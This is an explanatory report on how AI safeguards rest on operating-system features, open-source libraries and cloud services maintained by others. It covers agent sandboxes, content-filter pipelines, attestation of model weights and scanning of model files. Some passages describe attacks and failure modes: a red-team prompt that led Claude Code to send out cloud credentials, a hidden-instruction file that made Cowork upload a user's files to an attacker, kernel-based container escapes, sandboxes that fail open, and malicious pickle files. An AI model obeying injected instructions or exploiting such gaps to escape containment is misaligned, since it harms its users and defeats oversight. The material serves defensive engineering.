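# AI safeguards that depend on software and services maintained by others for other purposes

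## What does it mean for an AI safeguard to depend on someone else's software?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that prevents, limits or detects harm from an AI system. Examples include the sandbox that restricts what a coding agent can access, the filters that screen a chatbot's answers, the protections against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the logs that record what a model did. AI companies usually assemble these safeguards from operating-system features, free libraries and rented cloud services, most of which other people wrote for other purposes and still maintain. A safeguard's dependency is anything that it needs in order to work and that someone else maintains. The dependency's maintainer is the person, group or company that fixes it, releases new versions and decides its future.

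Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that lets the model Claude write and run software on a developer's own computer. For example, a developer might ask it to run a project's tests. Claude issues a command in the shell, the computer's text interface, and the tests start other programs. One of those programs might try to open the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It may do this by accident or because an attacker planted it. The attempt fails if the developer has switched on Claude Code's sandbox and set it to block the key folder. The sandbox restricts programs to the files and network addresses that its settings allow.

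At that moment the kernel, the core of the operating system, does the blocking, not Claude or any code from Anthropic. A program can read a disk only through the kernel, which controls what each program may do with files, memory and the network. On a Mac, the kernel applies rules set through Seatbelt, a framework that comes with macOS. On Linux, it applies restrictions that bubblewrap, a small open-source tool, sets up before the command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, this boundary holds whatever the model chose to run, and it covers every process that the command starts. But Claude's built-in tool for reading files runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's rule about the key folder has no effect on it, and only Claude Code's own permission rules can block it.

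The developer in this story was careful. The sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can read the whole computer, including stored passwords and keys, until someone lists the paths to deny. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about sandboxing coding agents on Macs, reports anecdotally that most users of such agents run no sandbox. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, applies one in its default mode. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page, Codex too relies on Seatbelt on a Mac, and OpenAI asks Linux users to install bubblewrap.

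Some AI safeguards rely on the operating system because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still miss an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Only a limit on which files the agent could read, or where it could send data, would have stopped the theft.

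### The trusted computing base

Computer security has an old term, the trusted computing base, for everything that a protection depends on. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on" and distinguishes it from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

On a Linux laptop, the trusted computing base for the promise that no shell command from Claude can read the SSH keys starts with Anthropic's own code. Claude Code has to start the command inside the sandbox and pass on the right rules. Then bubblewrap has to set up the restrictions as instructed, and the kernel, tens of millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors, has to enforce them. The processor and its firmware have to work correctly. The Linux distribution, such as Ubuntu, matters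 too because it packages the kernel and bubblewrap and sets policies on what bubblewrap may do. For this one promise, the trusted computing base excludes Claude itself, the tests and whatever the tests download. The merit of the design is that the keys stay private however these go wrong. But most of what has to work is code that Anthropic did not write, and the total is rather large compared with the "small amount" described in 1992.

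Other forms of isolation rely on different software, but it still isn't all the AI company's own. A container, an isolated environment that developers use to package and run software, shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents in data centres, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is isolated by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and the hypervisor comes from Apple or Microsoft.

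The trusted computing base can also include AI models. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and in the product's "auto mode" a second model, a classifier, reviews the request. The safeguard is then only as good as the classifier, and Anthropic reports that auto mode misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, also relies on language models for two of its checks, and nobody has yet measured how well they resist attack in this kind of work. The paper acknowledges that its trusted base is large and mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, draws the boundary wider to include the model's weights, the store of passwords and keys, and the index of a company's private documents. It still treats the model's output as untrusted, which is consistent because tampering with the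 weights could undermine the whole system, but even an untampered model can follow a malicious instruction.

In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors, system-call filters and container software it took off the shelf held up, while its own additions broke. In one case, Cowork's network filter, which Anthropic had written itself, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, as it had to. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could get Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic thinks the standard components did better because they have faced determined attackers for much longer than anything a company could write for itself. This is one company's account of the failures it knows about, so it cannot show that the kernel underneath is sound, but it is still a good reason not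 to answer the dependency problem by rewriting everything in-house.

### What the maintainers have promised

Much of this software is open source, meaning its licence lets anyone use, copy and change the code for free. These licences usually also provide the code "as is", without warranty, so a company whose safeguard breaks generally has no claim on the people who wrote the broken part. Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, objects to the phrase "software supply chain" because a volunteer who publishes code "as is" has no business relationship with the firms that use it. He paraphrases such licences as "If you use this, I owe you nothing" (quoted in Changelog's short notice of the essay, also titled *I am not a supplier*).

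The firms usually get the code from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI or npm from which developers download libraries. In OpenSSF's open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), the people who run several registries write that every modern application depends on these services. An optional part of Claude Code's sandbox, which blocks a route from a confined command to other programs on the same machine, comes through npm. Engineers call the project that produces a component "upstream" and the products that use it "downstream". Fixes pass downstream, but the people upstream often don't learn who is using the component or for what.

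A maintainer has a safety mandate if it has accepted a duty, by contract, law or stated purpose, to keep an AI safeguard working. Most maintainers have no such mandate, and their aims vary considerably.

Some of this software has no security purpose. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs socat, which relays data between two connections, and ripgrep, which searches text. Both are general-purpose tools whose developers had no reason to think about confining anything. Bubblewrap is a borderline case. Its maintainers treat some bugs as vulnerabilities, but its security policy describes it as a kit for building sandboxes and makes the calling program responsible for its own security model. When an app packaged with Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux software, was found to be able to send input to the terminal that had launched it, bubblewrap's maintainers counted this as a vulnerability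 in Flatpak. By the same reasoning, a mistake in how Claude Code sets up bubblewrap is Anthropic's responsibility.

Apple and the Linux kernel developers do aim for security, though not for AI safety. Apple's *App Sandbox* page describes the feature as a way to contain the damage if an app becomes compromised, and does not mention AI. Apple requires the sandbox for every app in the Mac App Store, so it has strong reasons of its own to keep the sandbox secure. Apple's *System Integrity Protection* page lists sandboxing among macOS's kernel-level protections. A company that uses the same software to confine an AI agent benefits from this security work, though the maintainers do it for other reasons.

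The Linux kernel developers write on the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page that they take security very seriously. They run a private list for reports and will withhold a finished fix for an undisclosed bug for at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. They also describe their security team there as "not a formal body", so it cannot sign confidentiality agreements. On the documentation's *CVEs* page, they tell users to work out whether a given flaw matters to them, because "we do not know your use case". The developers may not know that an AI safeguard depends on the code they are changing. This position is common among maintainers of software that safeguards use, and their lack of a safety mandate does not mean they are careless.

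A few maintainers do have an AI safety mandate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a set of sandboxes for running these tests without endangering real systems. Its announcement, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, lists the American government's AI testing centre and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, among the users. According to the institute, Apollo later replaced its in-house testing software with the institute's after a three-month trial, partly because of the sandboxes. Other safety organisations therefore now depend on the institute's software. But the toolkit consists of plugins for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, which are general-purpose products for running containers and virtual machines, and the institute's mandate does not bind the people who maintain them.

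Software built specifically as an AI safeguard can also have bugs. Anthropic wrote its open-source sandbox package to confine agents. According to GitLab's advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an early version did not properly enforce network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains. A user who tried to block every domain could therefore end up with an open network. Anthropic has since fixed the bug.

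### Four ways to fail

A publicly known flaw in a dependency normally has a CVE, an entry in the common catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when developers fix it. The kernel team therefore gives a CVE number to every bug fix it identifies as potentially relevant to security, normally only after the fix is out. As a result, its CVEs mostly describe bugs that have already been fixed, but that remain on any machine without the update. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the maintainer knows about it, so there is no fix to install when the first attack happens.

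A maintainer can also withdraw or change a feature. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating the isolated environments it needs. The sandbox no longer worked on a standard installation, even though bubblewrap had no bug. Anthropic tells its users to add an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine, so the agent's sandbox works again but all other software on the machine loses a protection.

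Neglect is harder to notice because no single event marks it. A maintainer runs out of time or money, reports pile up, and people keep using an old version long after repairs have stopped. The kernel team assigns no CVEs for versions it no longer supports, so an outdated kernel can appear free of new vulnerabilities in the team's catalogue because the team has stopped checking it.

The last way is subversion, in which someone deliberately turns the component against its users. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software that the victims install or use to build their own. The best-known recent attempt came in 2024, when a trusted co-maintainer hid a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library.

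### Failing open and failing closed

When a safeguard breaks, the system either carries on without it (fails open) or stops (fails closed). Lampson and colleagues had a similar distinction in mind when they asked for systems to be "fail-secure", meaning that a fault outside the trusted computing base may cause the system to wrongly deny access but never to wrongly grant it.

Claude Code's sandbox can fail closed or fail open, depending on when a program it relies on fails. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own, and socat carries its traffic to a filter that checks each destination. If socat crashes while a command is running, the command should lose its connection, so the network limit fails closed. If socat is missing when Claude Code starts, the sandbox cannot start, and by default Claude Code then runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes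 Claude Code exit instead, and Anthropic suggests this for organisations that require sandboxing as a security measure.

One reason for the open default is that the sandbox does not run on native Windows, so Claude Code will not start there with that setting on. Anthropic encountered the drawback of failing closed with Cowork. The first version ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside, so that Claude could at least help diagnose the error, and kept code execution inside.

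A fail-closed setting also has to detect a failure before it can act on it. Claude Code checks for its dependencies at startup, which catches a missing package or an unsupported platform but would not catch an unpatched kernel flaw or a copy of bubblewrap that an attacker had altered to let certain commands through. In both of those cases the packages are present, so the check passes and the agent runs with a sandbox that appears to be on.

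## Which operating-system features confine AI agents, and who maintains them?

Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes from features the operating system already offers, so the same agent's sandbox differs between operating systems. On a Mac, it relies mainly on one feature. On Linux, the AI companies combine several smaller ones. Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI built a sandbox from user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules. On all three, the kernel enforces the limits by refusing system calls, the requests that programs make to it.

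### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt applies a profile, which is a policy written in a small rule language, to a single process (a running program). The profile sets out which files the process may read or write and which network connections it may make. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses a profile that matches the mode the developer has selected and launches each command with `sandbox-exec`, a tool that comes with macOS but that Apple has deprecated. The kernel then checks what the command does against the profile, and any program the command starts inherits the same limits.

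In Claude Code's sandbox, Seatbelt by default blocks every network connection except to a proxy. The proxy is a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and controls which addresses a command may contact.

Apple built Seatbelt on an older framework for making operating-system kernels easier to adapt to new security needs. Developers began that framework in 2000, and it shipped in the free operating system FreeBSD (Watson, 2013, *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*). Apple has included Seatbelt in macOS since the 2007 release, Leopard, and Google's Chrome browser relies on it too. Chromium's *OSX Sandboxing Design* assumes that an attacker could take over any sandboxed process at any moment, which is a sensible assumption for an agent's commands as well. But those commands need much more access than part of a browser does, because they include compilers, test runners and package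 installers. OpenAI adds a set of standard macOS permissions to some of its profiles so that common tools keep working.

Coding agents use Seatbelt through a direct interface that is mostly undocumented. *Sandboxing on macOS* distinguishes this interface, which gives full control over the sandbox profile, from the App Sandbox, a ready-made policy that Apple documents better. The agents need the direct interface because they write their own profiles, and Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* confirms that Chrome uses it too. Apple's published aims for the App Sandbox are therefore little guide to what an AI company can expect from the direct interface. The company also can't choose its version of Seatbelt. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running coding agents, Seatbelt's version is the macOS version, whereas bubblewrap is a separate package that can stay at a chosen version.

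### The pieces of a Linux sandbox

On Linux, agents are confined mainly with namespaces, which give a process its own view of some part of the system. A process in its own network namespace can access only the network connections that exist there, and one in its own mount namespace can access only the files placed in that view. Containers are built from namespaces. Salaün (2024) points out in *Landlock* that the designers of namespaces wanted to create separate views of the system, not to enforce access rules, and expected them to be used by administrators.

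Bubblewrap lets ordinary users create these views. It starts a command with an empty set of files and adds the folders that the calling program names, each either writable or read-only. According to its README, Bubblewrap inherits code from a helper in xdg-app, the packaging system now called Flatpak, which needed to isolate desktop applications from the rest of the computer. Bubblewrap is small, about 4,500 lines of C in Debian's copy, and its authors argue that a small tool is easier to audit. Its maintainers leave the security model to the caller because some users want a security boundary, while others only want to rearrange files for a program.

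Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. Its history shows that these dependencies can arise by accident. According to *Seccomp and sandboxing* (Corbet, 2009), the kernel developer Andrea Arcangeli added seccomp in 2005 for a side business that would let people rent out their computers' processors to strangers. A process in seccomp mode could make only four system calls, and the kernel killed it if it tried any other. The business had little success. In February 2009, after someone found a security hole in the code, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, wondered whether anyone used seccomp. Probably nobody did, but Google wanted to use it for Chrome.

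Seccomp's original mode allowed a process only four system calls, too few for a browser. In 2012 the Linux kernel gained a version that lets a process attach its own filter, and the kernel's change log shows that some of that work came from a Chromium address. rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) explains that the kernel runs the filter before the code that would carry out a system call, so a forbidden call never reaches that code. The filter can check the call's number and raw arguments, but it can't tell which file the call concerns. It therefore works well for forbidding whole kinds of request, such as opening a new network connection, but not for protecting one folder.

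Landlock, which Mickaël Salaün wrote and maintains, restricts access to files. He began it in 2016 as an extension of seccomp, found that the system-call layer was the wrong place for such checks, and redesigned it several times before the 34th version entered the kernel in 2021. He wanted any Linux application to be able to confine itself without an administrator's help. A process gives the kernel a list of the folders it needs and what it will do in each, and the kernel then refuses the other file operations that the policy covers. According to the kernel's current documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), child processes inherit these restrictions, and a process can add more but never remove any.

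In November 2025, Codex relied on Landlock for file access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). In March 2026, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default and kept Landlock as a fallback that users can select. The way Landlock combines rules probably contributed to the change. Within one set of rules, a process may write to a file if any rule along the file's path allows it, so a rule that allows writing to a project folder also allows writing to everything inside it. OpenAI wants some subfolders to stay read-only, which bubblewrap can enforce directly.

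Landlock can also fail open. Older kernels support fewer of its restrictions, and Salaün advises developers to apply whatever the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. This is reasonable for an ordinary application, because some protection is better than none, but an AI company that needs a particular restriction has to check for it and refuse to run the agent if it is missing.

### Installing a package, step by step

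Suppose a developer on Ubuntu asks Codex to add a library to a JavaScript project, and the model issues the command `npm install`. By default, Codex's commands have no network access, so the agent would have to ask for approval before downloading anything. This developer has already turned on network access and Codex's optional proxy, and has allowed one address, npm's package registry.

Codex passes the command to a helper program, which builds the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the helper first looks for an installed copy of bubblewrap, ignoring any copy in the current folder, and uses a bundled copy if it finds none. It then uses bubblewrap to give the command read-only access to the whole disk, and makes the project folder writable. It sets a few subfolders of the project back to read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which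 holds Codex's settings.

The developer may also have listed files that commands must not read, such as all files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords. The helper searches for these files with ripgrep, if installed, and hides any it finds. If the search hits an error, the helper does not build the sandbox.

Next, the command gets its own process namespace, so it can't see the other programs running on the computer, and its own network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. The helper sets up a bridge from inside this network namespace to the proxy outside it. It also turns on a kernel setting that stops the command from gaining extra privileges, for instance by starting a program that normally runs as administrator. Finally, before `npm` starts, the helper attaches a seccomp filter that stops the command from opening new local sockets, the kind of channel the bridge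 uses to reach the proxy.

When `npm` reads its configuration, the seccomp filter first checks the system call and allows it. The kernel then finds the file in the command's view of the disk, checks the user's ordinary file permissions and opens it. When `npm` contacts the registry, the request travels over the bridge to the proxy, which checks the address against the developer's list. Deny rules override allow rules. The proxy also looks up the numerical address behind the name and normally refuses the request if that address belongs to the developer's own computer or a private network. The registry passes both checks, and the download begins.

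`npm` can save the library because the project folder is writable. But it usually also keeps a cache of its downloads in the user's home folder, where the kernel blocks the write. The developer has to move the cache or make its folder writable too. Anthropic mentions `npm` among the tools that may need such an exception in Claude Code.

Some packages also run their own scripts during installation. A sandbox is useful here because the developer and the model may never have read these scripts. The scripts inherit every restriction on `npm`, so the kernel returns an error if one tries to change the user's shell configuration file, and the proxy blocks connections to addresses that aren't on the list. However, a script can read most of the user's documents, because Codex by default lets commands read files almost anywhere. The network rules therefore have to keep those documents from leaving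 the computer.

Claude Code's sandbox works in much the same way on Linux, with some differences. Its proxy is always part of the sandbox, and the list of allowed addresses starts empty. When a command needs a new address, Claude Code normally asks the developer, or in auto mode has the classifier review it. A program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, can't connect at all. An optional seccomp filter blocks local sockets. Claude Code also protects more files inside the project, including shell start-up files and its own settings, because a command that could edit those might give itself more access in the next session.

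In both products, the proxy filters connections by site. A network namespace can cut a command off from the network completely, but it can't allow only trusted websites. Claude Code's proxy relies on the domain name the program requests and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic leaves it to the user to allow only trusted domains. So on Linux the kernel prevents a command from bypassing the proxy, but the AI company's own code controls which sites the command can reach.

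### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let Codex run any command without approval. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen describes three existing Windows features that his team considered and rejected.

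AppContainer, Microsoft's sandbox for applications, provides strong isolation but suits applications whose exact needs are known in advance. Codex may run Git, Python, a package manager or any other program the model selects. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, provides a stronger boundary, but Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools. Windows Sandbox is also not included in the Home edition of Windows.

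The team also looked at integrity levels, labels that Windows puts on files and processes to show how far it trusts them. A process with a low label can't write to a file with a higher one. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at the low level and given the project folder a low label so that they could write to it. But then every other low-level process could have written to the project too, and Wiesen thought this changed the meaning of the folder too much.

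OpenAI built its own sandbox from more basic Windows features. Windows gives every user and group a security identifier, which it uses to decide who may open which files. A program can also create an identifier that doesn't belong to any user or group. OpenAI created one for the sandbox, allowed it to write to the project folder and denied it write access to the protected subfolders. It then ran each command with a restricted token, a record of the process's identity. With this token, Windows allows a write only if the user has permission and so does at least one identifier on a short list that includes the sandbox's own.

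This worked for files but not for the network. OpenAI wanted the first version to run without administrator rights, which are needed to add firewall rules. The first version instead changed settings that many programs check before connecting, so that their connections would fail. Programs could ignore those settings, and Wiesen considered this approach too weak to stop hostile code.

Even an administrator couldn't write a firewall rule that matched processes by the sandbox's special identifier. A rule for the user's account would have covered everything that user ran, and a rule for Python would have blocked Python everywhere. OpenAI therefore had Codex run the commands as a different user. During setup, which now needs an administrator's approval, Codex creates two new Windows accounts and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them.

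One Windows user normally can't read another's files, so the setup program has to give the new sandbox accounts access to the developer's folders. Codex's main program also couldn't reliably start a restricted command under a different account, so OpenAI wrote another program to do that. The finished sandbox needs three of OpenAI's programs, while the Mac version needs little more than a profile. OpenAI's documentation still lists the simpler Windows version, which needs no administrator, as a setting.

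Microsoft maintains the Windows identifiers, tokens and firewall for managing users and networks, and it has strong reasons to keep each working. Only OpenAI maintains the combination of them that confines its agent, so OpenAI has to notice if a change in Windows affects how they work together. Anthropic has avoided this work so far by sending Windows users to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

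### How hosted agents are isolated

Agents can also run on a company's servers. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase with network access installs the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets needed only for setup, and the agent works offline by default. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines, and it recommends one to users who need the agent to have a separate kernel.

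There are three common designs for isolating code on a server. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that use them, all on the same Linux machine with default settings.

The standard container tool is runc. It sets up namespaces and resource limits, starts the program and leaves it to run. The program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which the container shares. In Daytona, a product built on runc, the kernel version visible inside the sandbox matched the host's.

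gVisor puts another kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in the language Go, and it imitates Linux. When the agent's code makes a system call, the Sentry handles it and asks the host's kernel only for what it can't do itself. A seccomp filter limits the Sentry to 84 system calls. The sandbox still depends on the host's kernel, but the agent's code never calls it directly. It also sees much less hardware, with 15 device entries in the test compared with 268 in Daytona.

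A microVM is a small virtual machine that isolates one workload and has its own Linux kernel. The processor keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, such as Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor, provides a virtual disk and network card. The agent's system calls stay inside the microVM. The microVM and the host share the physical processor, the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines, and the program that provides the virtual hardware. Firecracker restricts itself to 55 system calls, again with seccomp.

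Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many different system calls reached the host during a light task and a heavier one. The counts were 5 and 8 for Cloud Hypervisor, 13 and 13 for Firecracker, 33 and 41 for gVisor, and 57 and 62 for runc. By this measure, the two microVMs, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, expose the least of the host's kernel.

In another test, the researchers chose 14 kernel features that past attacks had used and counted how many a program in each sandbox could reach. gVisor allowed 5, and E2B, a product built on Firecracker, allowed 7. Daytona allowed 11, but Arrakis, a microVM product built on Cloud Hypervisor, allowed 12, partly because it let programs inside use the processor's virtualisation features. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily break out through it, and in a microVM the kernel that responds may be the guest's own. Still, the result is a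 reason not to judge a product by its type of isolation alone.

### Who maintains and pays for them

The table lists what each feature was originally for, who looks after it and where the money comes from.

| Feature | Original purpose | Maintainer | Source of funding | AI products that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Containing compromised applications | Apple | Apple | Claude Code, Codex |
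| Namespaces | Separate views of the system, mainly for containers | Linux kernel developers | Mostly the developers' employers | Claude Code, Codex, Daytona |
| Seccomp | Renting out processors to strangers; later, Chrome | Linux kernel developers | Arcangeli's own project; later, Google | Codex; optional in Claude Code; also used by gVisor and Firecracker |
| Landlock | Letting applications confine themselves | Mickaël Salaün, within the Linux kernel | ANSSI, then Microsoft | Codex, as a fallback |
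| Bubblewrap | Packaging desktop applications | Open-source contributors | No dedicated source listed | Claude Code, Codex |
| Windows identifiers, tokens and firewall | Managing users, files and network traffic | Microsoft | Microsoft | Codex |
| runc | Running standard containers | Open Container Initiative | Companies that back the initiative | Daytona |
| gVisor | Isolating applications from the host | Google | Google | Operators run AI-written code in it directly |
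| Firecracker | Running customers' short jobs in Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Amazon | E2B |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Running virtual machines in data centres | A Linux Foundation project | Companies that contribute to it | Arrakis |

Most of the money for maintaining these features comes from companies that, like Apple, need them for their own products, such as phones, browsers and cloud services.

It is less clear who will pay for future repairs to Landlock. The copyright lines in Salaün's documentation name ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, for 2019 and 2020, and Microsoft for 2021 and 2022, which suggests that these organizations supported the work in those years.

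Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap by default to build their Linux sandboxes, but its funding is the hardest to trace. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, had no record of bubblewrap having a funding file, which projects use to tell users how to donate. Bubblewrap was probably not asking for donations this way, though employers may well pay some of its contributors.

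## Which libraries, cloud services and chips do other safeguards rest on?

Sandboxes rely mainly on the kernel, while other AI safeguards rely on a wider mix of parts. Machine-learning libraries run the filters on chatbots, special processor features protect model weights from theft, and the certificate system behind secure websites supports labels on AI-made images. AI companies publish little about what their internal safeguards are built from, so the best-documented examples are test environments with published manuals and products that anyone can buy or download.

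### How a content filter handles a request

A content filter checks what people send to a model and what the model writes back. A company can run its filters in an AI gateway, which is software that passes requests from the company's applications to AI models. The gateway can log each exchange, enforce a spending limit and call a filter. An administrator can change the filter for every application in one place, but a broken gateway also affects every application.

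The software company BerriAI maintains LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM's published package once. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists filters the gateway can call, including ones from IBM, Lakera and Lasso Security. A bank could, for example, run its customer chatbot through LiteLLM and check each message on its own servers with Llama Guard 3, a free classifier from Meta.

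When a customer types a question, the bank's chatbot sends it to the LiteLLM gateway. The bank has already chosen when the filter runs. According to LiteLLM, a "pre-call" check finishes before the model receives the question, and a "post-call" check looks at both the question and the answer. A "during-call" check runs while the model is working, and the gateway holds back the answer until the check is done. This saves time, but the model receives the question before the check finishes, so a during-call check is the wrong choice if the bank wants to keep account numbers away from an outside model provider.

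LiteLLM then passes the question to the server that runs the classifier. The bank's server uses vLLM, an open-source library for serving language models. The library began at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. The server puts the question into a template that also contains Llama Guard's instructions and its list of hazard categories.

The tokenizer then splits the text into short pieces and replaces each with a number, because the classifier works only with numbers. Hugging Face, a company best known for its site for sharing AI models, maintains the standard tokenizer library. It also maintains Transformers, a library of model code that vLLM uses to load tokenizers and model settings. If an update changes the template or the tokenizer, the classifier receives text in a form it wasn't trained on. This is easy to miss because the classifier still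 returns a verdict.

PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, then runs Llama Guard's calculations on a graphics chip, using Nvidia's drivers. Meta created PyTorch and later handed it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the categories it assigns to the message.

The gateway reads the verdict, forwards or blocks the question, and records what happened. LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails*, the manual for one commercial filter, describes a record with the filter's full response, the time it took, and whether it passed the message, intervened or failed to respond. LiteLLM can send such records to a log store the bank has chosen, such as Amazon's S3 storage service. If that connection breaks, the chatbot can still answer, so customers may notice nothing. The bank would find the gap only when it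 needed the records for an investigation.

Judging a single question therefore depends on BerriAI, Meta, Hugging Face, the PyTorch Foundation and Nvidia, and recording the verdict depends on Amazon. Of the parts these organizations supply, only Meta's classifier is designed specifically to make AI safer.

The bank could instead rent most of this from one company. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a filter that also uses Llama Guard 3. Cloudflare runs it on Workers AI, its general service for running AI models. Customers can set each of 13 hazard categories to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and responses. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the service still used this classifier in August 2026, more than a year after Meta released Llama Guard 4. Cloudflare decides whether to change the model later and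 promises to document any change.

Both products can fail closed when a filter is unavailable. If a customer has set any category to block and Workers AI does not respond, Cloudflare blocks the request. LiteLLM's connection to Enkrypt AI raises an error if the filter service fails or rejects the request because of too much traffic. Neither precaution helps when the classifier responds but gives the wrong answer, as it might after a faulty tokenizer update. To catch such errors, the company has to keep testing the filter with messages it should block.

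### How remote attestation protects model weights

A company can encrypt its model's weights in storage, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls that server could then copy them from its memory. Some processors reduce this risk by encrypting a virtual machine's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it. Remote attestation lets the company check that a distant machine has this protection and is running approved software before the machine receives the key to the weights.

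Suppose an AI company rents a protected virtual machine from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The company has stored the weights there in encrypted form.

First, the hardware measures what is running. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data it was computed from. When the virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the first code in the virtual machine's memory. That code hashes the next piece of software before starting it, and so on up to the kernel. The Nvidia chip separately measures its own firmware and settings. This step depends on AMD and Nvidia, and on Microsoft, which supplies the virtual machine's early start-up code.

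Next, each chip signs its measurements with a secret key that never leaves the chip. AMD and Nvidia issue certificates confirming that these keys belong to genuine chips. The AMD chip's signed report can include a random number that the checking service has just sent, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. It can also include the fingerprint of a public key that the virtual machine has created.

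A verifier then checks that the signatures on the reports lead back to AMD and Nvidia, that neither company has revoked the certificates, and that the firmware is recent enough. It also compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Microsoft runs a verifier for Azure customers, and Nvidia runs one for its graphics chips. The AI company can run its own verifier instead, but it still needs the chip makers' certificates, as well as Nvidia's reference values for recognising genuine firmware.

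Finally, a key service releases the decryption key. On Azure, the company has configured Microsoft's Key Vault to do this only with the verifier's approval. Key Vault encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them over an encrypted link to the graphics chip.

Other clouds divide the work differently. Google offers protected virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors, and its own verifier and key service. Intel's version of the technology, TDX, follows the same steps, with Intel's certificates in place of AMD's. Amazon customers rely on Amazon for every step, because its Nitro system measures the software and signs the report, and its key service checks the report.

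The chip makers developed these features for cloud customers in general, such as banks and hospitals that must keep data private from the company hosting it. Protecting model weights is a newer use with a stronger attacker, since a government might want to steal the weights of a leading model. If Microsoft supplies the machine, the verifier and the key service, the arrangement protects well against another customer or a single dishonest employee, but less well against someone who has gained broader control of Microsoft's systems. A company worried about that has a reason to run the verifier and the key service itself.

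Attestation also can't show that the approved software is secure. If the kernel or vLLM has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights, the measurements still match and the key service still releases the key. When the kernel's maintainers fix such a flaw, the fixed kernel has a different measurement, so someone has to add the new measurement to the approved list and remove the old one. Until they remove the old one, a machine running the flawed kernel can still get the key.

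If the verifier goes down, machines that already have the key keep running, but new machines can't get it until the service returns.

### Scanning model files for malware

The danger can also come from the model file. Many models are stored as pickle files, a format from the programming language Python. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a list of instructions that Python follows when it loads the file. These instructions can import a function from other software and run it. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a model file, and the command will run as soon as someone loads the model.

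Researchers at the security company Wiz used a pickle file to run code on Hugging Face's systems and found weaknesses in its sandboxes. Hugging Face has since fixed these weaknesses.

Hugging Face runs several scans on the files people upload. According to its *Malware Scanning*, every file goes through ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, each time someone changes the repository. A second scan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones. It uses pickletools, a Python module that can read the file's instructions without running them. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and leaves the final judgement to the user.

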